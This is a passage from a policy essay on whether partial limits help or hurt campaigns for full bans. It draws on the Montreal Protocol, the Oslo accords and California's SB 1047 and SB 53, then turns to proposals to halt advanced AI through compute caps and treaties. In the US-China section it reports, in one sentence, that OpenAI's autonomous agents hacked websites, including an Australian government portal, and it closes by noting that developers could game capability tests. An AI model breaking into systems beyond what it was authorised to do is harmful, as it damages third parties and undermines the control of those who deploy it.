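Even if the limit destroyed all hope of a ban, A should accept it unless refusing left more than a 60 per cent chance of the ban, and campaigners seldom have odds that good. The objection is much stronger against a limit that achieves little by itself. If *q* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.4, A should accept the limit worth 6 and refuse the one worth 1. Another reason to accept a limit is that it brings benefits while the campaign for a ban continues.

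Some evidence suggests that small measures can reduce support for larger ones. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that people became less willing to back a carbon tax when they could choose a mild measure that steered households towards green energy. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the mild measure would achieve. A government that accepts a partial limit can counter this effect by stating what the limit leaves undone, and declaring an end goal is one way to do that.

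Refusing partial agreements may not keep up the pressure either. Davis (1986), an American naval officer, argued in *Getting From Some to More*, a paper for a State Department seminar, that the Geneva arms talks were soothing Western publics without producing any agreement. People saw their governments trying, so they did not press hard for a result. Davis described this as theatre, though Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty eighteen months later. A campaign that holds out for a ban should therefore expect some of its support to fade during long talks, which also lowers *p*.

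### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known case of a partial limit that grew into a ban. In late 1986 the United States proposed freezing the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and later cutting it by up to 95 per cent. The European Community, whose companies exported CFCs, wanted only a cap on production. In September 1987 they compromised on a 50 per cent cut. The treaty's preamble nevertheless named eliminating these chemicals as the ultimate objective, depending on what scientists learned.

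| Year of decision | Cut in the main CFCs required of industrial countries | Date it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 50% | Mid-1998 |
| 1990 | 100% | 2000 |
| 1992 | 100% | 1996 |

In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFCs by half, and three years later they agreed to phase them out. Progress sped up after the partial deal, which suggests that the deal did not reduce support for elimination. New science was one reason for the faster pace. In March 1988 an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs.

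The treaty also changed what companies wanted. Once a firm had spent money on substitutes, it would profit from an earlier ban on the old product. Chisik (1998) describes a similar effect in a model of trade agreements, in which businesses invest in serving a foreign market, so their government would lose more by breaking the agreement later. Cooperation starts slowly and deepens as these investments build up. In such cases an early step makes later ones easier, and *q* rises without anyone changing the declared goal.

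Poorer countries needed more persuasion. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members set up a fund to help pay for new equipment. They planned to spend $160 million over three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Members had also agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries another reason to join. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

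Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Unlike the agreement in the simple missile model, this one survived the violation, because the other members could detect it and press China to act without giving up their own cuts.

The Montreal Protocol was an easier case than disarmament because companies could replace CFCs and no country would gain a military advantage by being the last to keep them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates even implied that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States if it acted alone, so it had little reason to cheat. The case is good evidence that a partial agreement need not reduce support for the full aim, but weaker evidence on whether small steps can keep rivals cooperating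 when each would prefer to cheat.

### Starting with few members

An agreement can also grow by adding members. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states seeking deep cooperation should often begin with the most willing governments and admit others later. An agreement that includes everyone from the start has to suit its reluctant members, and may stay shallow for years.

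Suppose five states want cuts of 80, 70, 60, 30 and 20 per cent, any change requires a two-thirds majority, and each state votes for deeper cuts only up to the level it wants. If all five begin together, four must agree, so the cut stops at 30 per cent. If the three most willing begin alone, two votes are enough and they reach 70 per cent. The other two cannot weaken the cut when they join, because the states that want 80 and 70 per cent can block them.

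This depends on the reluctant states preferring a 70 per cent cut inside the agreement to staying outside. The Montreal Protocol's fund and trade restrictions met that condition. Its first members also produced most of the world's CFCs, so their cuts mattered even before China and India joined. The landmine treaty started with willing states too, but it offered little that Russia, China or the United States wanted, and they stayed out.

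### The Oslo accords

Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) tried to build trust in stages without agreeing on the final outcome. PIN•Points (2015), from a network of negotiation researchers, suggests that the rise of Hamas gave both sides a reason to negotiate. In September 1993 they agreed to five years of interim Palestinian self-government. Israeli forces would withdraw first from most of Gaza and from Jericho, and later from other parts of the West Bank. Talks on a permanent settlement were to begin by the third year.

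The Oslo accords put off the hardest questions, including borders, Jerusalem, refugees and Israeli settlements. They did not promise a Palestinian state. Most Palestinians expected one, while Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin told the Israeli parliament in October 1995 that the result would be "less than a state". An agreement signed the month before called for three further Israeli withdrawals but did not set their size.

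Because the final terms were unsettled, each side had reason to protect its position for the final talks. If Israel gave up land early, it could not trade that land later. The number of settlers in the West Bank, not counting East Jerusalem, grew from about 110,000 in 1993 to more than 190,000 in 2000, which convinced many Palestinians that waiting would leave them with less. Many Israelis concluded from continuing attacks that withdrawals were not bringing security. In the model's terms, both sides had lowered their estimate of *h*, the chance that the later steps would come.

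Opponents of the accords did much to undermine them. An Israeli settler killed 29 Palestinians in Hebron in 1994, and a Jewish extremist assassinated Rabin in November 1995. Hamas bombings in early 1996 helped Benjamin Netanyahu, who had opposed the accords, win an election by about one percentage point. The interim period ended in May 1999 without a settlement. The Camp David summit failed in July 2000, and a Palestinian uprising began that September.

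An agreed end point might not have saved the process, because the two sides would probably have signed nothing in 1993 if they had insisted on one. A stated end point would also have given violent opponents a clearer target. But without one, each side saw delays as evidence that the other never meant to finish. The interim division of the West Bank, which left about 60 per cent of it under full Israeli control, outlasted its five-year term by decades. Critics of partial deals fear this outcome, in which the Palestinians accepted a partial arrangement as a route to statehood and were left with the arrangement.

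### Choosing what happens next

Negotiators who cannot agree on a final settlement can still agree on what happens if later talks fail. That choice determines which side gains from delay.

| Design | If members cannot agree on the next step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed end point without dates | Existing limits continue, and members still owe further cuts | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Open end | Existing limits continue, with no agreed direction | Oslo accords, in practice |
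| Expiry date | Limits lapse | New START |
| Review conference | Existing limits continue until the next review | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Automatic tightening | The next cut takes effect anyway | Montreal Protocol |

Members can appeal to an agreed end point that has no dates, but a government content with the present limits can wait indefinitely. The Biological Weapons Convention's duty to keep negotiating about chemical weapons had the same weakness. Review conferences let members regularly ask for more. They failed to agree at three conferences in a row, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, but still kept the treaty.

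An expiry date puts more pressure on all members, since they must act to keep what they have. It gives a dissatisfied state leverage, which many non-nuclear states lost when they made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995. But it can end useful limits, as happened when New START expired in February 2026. If nobody expects a renewal, the treaty's last years resemble the last step in the missile model, when a side loses nothing by cheating.

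Automatic tightening shifts the advantage of delay from opponents to supporters, because opponents must win agreement to stop the next cut. But it also makes the end goal more threatening to a government that doesn't share it. In the running example, if automatic tightening raised the chance that the limit leads to a ban from 0.2 to 0.8, B would refuse unless A paid. If they split the gains evenly, A would pay 5.6 instead of 2.9, and each side would end up with 3.6 instead of 3.9, so even A would do better with the looser agreement.

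For such a counterpart, a fixed stopping point may work better. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 article, describes a government publishing a timetable for reducing its forces to a set level. If a treaty did the same, B would know how far the cuts go, and further cuts would require a new agreement. A could still campaign for a ban, but signing the limit would no longer commit B to one.

Schelling gave another reason to keep small agreements separate. If minor issues become attached to the "ultimate issue", a government may not offer to settle one of them for fear of seeming overeager for the whole settlement. He advised rivals to keep some minor matters available for negotiation because each success makes the next proposal look less like a sign of weakness.

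The Montreal Protocol combined several of these designs. It set dates for the first cuts and required a scientific and economic assessment at least every four years. A two-thirds majority could speed up the cuts for all members without a new round of ratification, provided it represented enough of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. Reluctant governments could accept the 50 per cent cut in 1987 knowing that the case for going further would depend partly on evidence. A similar rule would suit caps on AI computing power, since a fixed number could soon be out of date, but governments would have to trust whoever did the assessment.

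## Halting advanced AI: the stated aim and the limits under discussion

The Montreal Protocol began with a 50 per cent cut in the chemicals it covered and the stated objective of eliminating them. Campaigners against advanced AI have named an equally sweeping goal, but governments have not yet agreed to anything comparable to that first cut. Their agreements to discuss risks, warn one another about incidents and keep humans involved in major military decisions do not restrict what a company may build.

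### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company four months later.

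This was a limited demand, since the pause could end after six months and did not apply to existing systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign because he thought the demand was too weak. He argued in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce the ban.

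In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The prohibition would last longer than the pause proposed in 2023 but cover less, because companies could keep improving their models until they came close to superintelligence. The statement did not specify what governments should forbid in the meantime.

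### The draft agreement

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) proposed an answer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and that might last for decades. Its main limits are on training, the process in which a model learns from data. Computer scientists measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

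| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring, using approved methods only |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards more capable general AI, or that would weaken verification | Forbidden, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars |
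| Running existing models | Allowed |

These limits are strict enough that the draft would have forbidden training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. The limit on chips fits the limits on training fairly well, because a group hiding 16 H100s could do some unapproved training but could not quickly do much of the forbidden kind. If an H100 manages about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

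Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and might later rely on tamper-resistant devices built into the chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them. Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

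Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign the agreement they propose. They offer it as an end goal, to be approached in stages that start with transparency and confidence-building measures. They do not make a full halt a precondition for smaller steps, much as Obama treated nuclear abolition in his Prague speech. They also acknowledge that a halt would mean forgoing the benefits of better AI, exposing secrets to inspectors and losing the American lead.

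### Whether to say it openly

Those who favour stating the full aim expect that doing so will change what leaders believe about the danger. Scher and colleagues think that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to stop, but that leaders who understood the danger would act, since governments already impose strict safeguards against far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power. Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's essay on courage, expects blunt speech to make leaders understand the danger. In December 2022, the researcher Katja Grace argued that many people who feared AI had never proposed slowing it down because they assumed it was impossible, although societies have held back from other valuable technologies, such as human cloning. If everyone stays silent because they expect a refusal, nobody finds out how many would have agreed.

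None of these arguments depends on making a smaller request look modest by comparison. If the campaign persuades a government that the danger is real, that government should also value a limit more highly, but a government that isn't persuaded has only heard a demand it considers absurd.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in September 2023 that a pause would probably backfire. Safety researchers learn by studying the newest models, so a pause would leave them working on outdated ones. If only some countries stopped, development would move to places that took less care. Chip makers would keep producing during the pause, so developers could suddenly train much larger models when it ended. If the stock of chips doubled every year, the first training run after a three-year pause could be eight times as large as the last one before it.

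The MIRI draft addresses some of this by covering every country, tracking chips and restricting research. It also expresses doubt that early access to stronger models would make safety research succeed in time. But it concedes that, even with inspections, a state might run a secret project, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. The least cautious governments would then continue development after the most cautious had stopped.

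Most of Belrose's objections are to a halt itself, and they would be just as strong if nobody had announced the goal. Announcing it might do further harm, because a company that expects a cap next year has a reason to buy chips and train its largest models now. There is little sign of this so far. Companies have been buying chips as fast as they can, but competition is enough to explain that, and few of them seem to expect a cap.

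Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected to the 2025 statement on other grounds. He argued that nobody could show superintelligence was safe without building some of it, so a ban would require an approved institution to build it, and that institution would hold dangerous power. This is a fair criticism of the statement, which did not say who would produce the evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues do list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt. In response to the worry about power, they note that perhaps one to ten people at a private company would currently control the first superintelligence.

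Others share the fear but would start with limits. In October 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, wrote that he would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him. Since it was not, he supported company policies that set out which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, or a stop if the safeguards were not ready. People who disagreed about the overall risk could agree on these policies. He thought their main drawback was that the public might consider them sufficient. Siméon Campos, who runs a French AI safety organisation, replied that the policies were too vague to count as risk management and in effect let companies set the standards by which they would be judged.

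The arms control record offers some support to both sides. Small agreements have often survived alongside large goals, which favours Karnofsky's approach. But his worry about false reassurance closely resembles the complaint that the 1963 test ban calmed the public while testing continued underground. Campaigners can reduce this danger by supporting a limit and saying plainly what it leaves out.

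### What governments did after the calls

Several limited measures followed the 2023 letter. In July seven companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House. In October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The letter probably helped by putting the subject on front pages, but ChatGPT had appeared four months earlier and would have drawn governments' attention anyway.

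The United States and China took longer to begin regular talks. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Neither agreement limits the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

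Trump ruled out anything larger as Xi's visit ended. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". He did not make clear whether "they" meant the Chinese or people who want AI to slow down. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open up the technology to China.

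His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was more worried. He supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In the running example, B had the same fear about signing a limit. This fear did not prevent the agreement between the US and China, but it may be why the agreement contains little.

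China also has a larger goal. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that its foreign ministry, asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, said the United Nations should be the main channel. But the ministry did not make this a condition for talking to Washington, and it called the bilateral talks an important path in their own right.

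In November the two governments again kept the subject separate from their rivalry. On the 16th the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders' understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the same summit, however, he told other leaders that he opposed "any form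 of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

The next round of the dialogue was due that month. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Yuyuan Tantian expected them to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and how to give other countries a voice. Its Chinese commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cites people close to the negotiations. Writing in Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the talks then move on to what developers must do before they release a system.

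The Taiwanese news site UDN reported on 21 November that both governments had confirmed the meeting for the 27th. Press coverage up to early December does not make clear whether it took place. Relations had worsened by then. On 30 November Washington warned American firms about the growing risks of operating in China, and Beijing accused Washington of smearing China, but Trump and Xi still expected to meet in Miami in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

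The calls for a halt did not stop the two governments from talking, and there is little evidence that the calls led to the talks. Officials had more immediate reasons to talk. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, and a similar intrusion between the two powers could look like a deliberate attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, said Trump's confidence in the American lead also made it easier for him to approve talks, but thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Kratsios's warning is the best evidence that calls for a halt did harm, but he was objecting to global governance, which China and many other governments support without calling for a halt.

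### California's two bills

California is a clearer example of a large request followed by a smaller one. In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against mass casualties and other severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a smaller bill also by Wiener.

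| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | More than 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, with a yearly outside audit | Required and published, with no outside audit |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of severe harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
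| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 was the largest request that a legislature had seriously considered, although it would not have halted advanced AI and most of its supporters presented it as moderate. The two bills are therefore a rough test of whether asking for more first makes a smaller law easier to pass.

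Newsom said that a law based on a model's size and cost would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models could also be dangerous. Yet a year later he accepted SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but attached lighter duties to it, so the threshold can hardly have been the whole problem. The audits, the ban on risky releases and the large penalties probably mattered more, to him or to the companies lobbying him.

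Wiener made both requests and Newsom answered both, as in the door-in-the-face experiments, but this case differs in two ways. The effect in those experiments depended on making the second request immediately, and Wiener did not introduce SB 53 until January 2025. His second request also grew, which a sense of obligation cannot explain. SB 53 began as a narrow bill to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety plans and incident reports in July, after a group of experts that Newsom had convened at the time of the veto recommended more transparency.

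The first bill, SB 1047, seems to have helped mainly by starting a process. The fight over it led Newsom to appoint the experts, and their report gave him a reason to sign something. It also showed Wiener which duties the companies would fight hardest. It helped, too, that several large developers had by then published safety plans voluntarily, so the new law would require little more of them, and that Congress had failed to agree on its own rules. Still, it would be hard to argue that SB 1047 damaged the chances of a smaller law, though its supporters lost a year and may have lost some of the stronger duties for much longer.

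### How better algorithms erode a cap

California's laws use a computation threshold to decide who must take precautions, while a treaty could forbid all training runs above such a threshold. Training computation appeals to negotiators because frontier models need thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count. But it is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relation between the two changes every year.

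Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Suppose a treaty sets a fixed cap of 10^24 operations to keep everyone below the level of a model that takes 10^26 today. At that rate, the model's level would come within the cap after about 4.2 years, when the computation needed to reach it has fallen by a factor of 100 (3^4.2 ≈ 100).

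| Yearly fall in the computation needed | What a fixed cap permits after five years, compared with the start | Years until a 10^26 model fits under a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 32 times as much | 6.6 |
| Factor of 3 (the 2024 estimate) | 243 times as much | 4.2 |
| Factor of 5 | 3,125 times as much | 2.9 |
| Factor of 10 | 100,000 times as much | 2.0 |

The true rate may now be above three because AI systems do more of the research themselves. But a cap might slow it, because researchers often need large training runs to find out which ideas work. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

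Governments could lower the cap each year to compensate. At the estimated rate, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which is below the level that the MIRI draft leaves unrestricted. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years. Inspectors can visit data centres but not everyone who owns a powerful computer, and Scher and colleagues do not think they should. This is their main reason for also restricting research, which they say is normally a bad idea.

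An initial agreement that only capped computation would be easier to verify and accept than one that also restricted research, but it would just delay AI progress. Restricting research would make the halt last, but the restrictions would extend to universities and private conversations, and governments would find it much harder to win support for them.

### When to relax the limits

A government may be more willing to accept a cap if it knows how the cap will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with members leaving early. Finke considers "relaxation conditions", which would let the cap rise in steps. This would also reduce the sudden jump that Belrose feared.

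| What would allow a higher cap | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A fixed date passes | Developers prepare for the expiry, whether or not AI has become safer |
| Experts judge that the risk has fallen enough | Governments may weigh the dangers differently |
| AI causes few harmful incidents | Opponents of relaxation could stage some, and weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones |
| A single global project takes over development | Few states want to create so powerful a body, and one whose membership is required could hold out |
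| A new organisation writes the conditions later | The members may never agree on them |

This choice is harder because the coalition for a halt is broad. People can support the same prohibition for different reasons, such as fear of extinction, unemployment, engineered pandemics or the concentration of power, but they need to agree on a reason before they can agree that the problem is solved. Companies would also work hard to meet the literal terms of any condition, whatever its purpose.

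Finke recommends a five-year cap on computation, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Letting them choose the conditions later should make signing easier, but it gives leverage to whichever government most wants to resume development, since that government need only withhold its agreement and wait. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a fixed cap would also permit the equivalent of 243 times its original computation after five years. Unless members had also restricted research, the cap would already be much looser in effect by the time they voted on relaxing it.

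A member could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose this period by imagining a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building data centres. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Such a short notice period is not unusual, since about 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required four months or less.

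The notice period does less to protect members from one another. The MIRI draft lets countries keep their chips for running existing models, and a departing government could use them for training instead. At 10^15 operations a second each, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The other members would therefore have to do most of their persuading before the notice period ended. Finke himself would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI.

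### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

A country that scraps half its missiles can do less damage, so even a modest arms treaty helps. A cap on AI may help much less if the worst danger begins at some threshold of ability and the cap lets developers reach it. The MIRI draft sets its cap so low because nobody knows where such a threshold lies.

For the same reason, membership matters more in a halt to advanced AI than it did in the landmine ban. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of building a catastrophic system in the next decade. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent. If one developer stops, it falls by only 8 percentage points, to 59 per cent. Once four have stopped, persuading the last one removes the remaining 20 points. With landmines, each country that gave them up spared some people, whatever its neighbours did.

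This is the best argument for insisting on the full aim, but it does not make partial limits worthless. If researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a reliable way to control superintelligence, a cap that delays its arrival by four years gives them about a 34 per cent chance of finding one in that time. Limits can also reduce lesser dangers that have no sharp threshold, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. An incident channel could help prevent a war even if it did not slow development.

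The country in the lead has more to lose from stopping. Suppose that reaching superintelligence first is worth 30 to the leader and −10 to its rival, and that a catastrophe is worth −100 to each. If both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, racing is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 17 to the leader and 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 100 = −19 to the rival. If a halt is worth 0 to each, the rival wants it and the leader does not. The rival could in theory compensate the leader for stopping, but it would have to give up at least 17 of the 19 it stood to gain.

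On these figures, the rival would want a halt even if it thought the technology perfectly safe, so a leader has reason to suspect anyone who proposes one. If Trump's "they" meant the Chinese, this was probably his reasoning, although Beijing had publicly asked only for dialogue and a larger role for the United Nations. Trump said the lead was at least a year, but Finke uses an estimate of about seven months, and a smaller lead would be less valuable to protect.

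The leader's answer depends most on what it believes about the danger. In the example, it would stop without payment if it put the chance of catastrophe above 23 per cent. A 3 per cent chance would be enough if it put the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 instead of 100, which is closer to the view of people who fear extinction. An open campaign for a halt could therefore achieve more by changing these estimates than by affecting the bargaining. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that they would prefer slower development, but they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

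Stopping a training run is also easier to reverse than destroying a missile, so two patient governments could in principle halt training all at once, each ready to resume if the other cheated. But the threat to resume is useless if the cheating government reaches superintelligence before anyone notices.

Time is the greatest difficulty for a staged approach. Negotiators took 21 years to get from the biological weapons treaty to the chemical one, and the danger from those weapons did not triple each year in the meantime. If there is a 15 per cent chance each year that someone builds superintelligence, and the stages of an AI agreement are two years apart, there is about a 28 per cent chance that the next stage comes too late. In the earlier model of step sizes, where a gain next round is worth nine tenths of a gain now, this lowers the largest safe first cut from 44 per cent to 23 per cent.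 The risk of running out of time makes a large first step more urgent but also harder to enforce.

Governments could save time by agreeing on the later limits at the start and having them take effect when AI systems pass certain tests. Finke suggests restricting systems that can copy themselves without help, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Such rules would track the danger more closely than a cap on computation and would not weaken as algorithms improved. But a determined developer could game any test of these abilities that exists so far.
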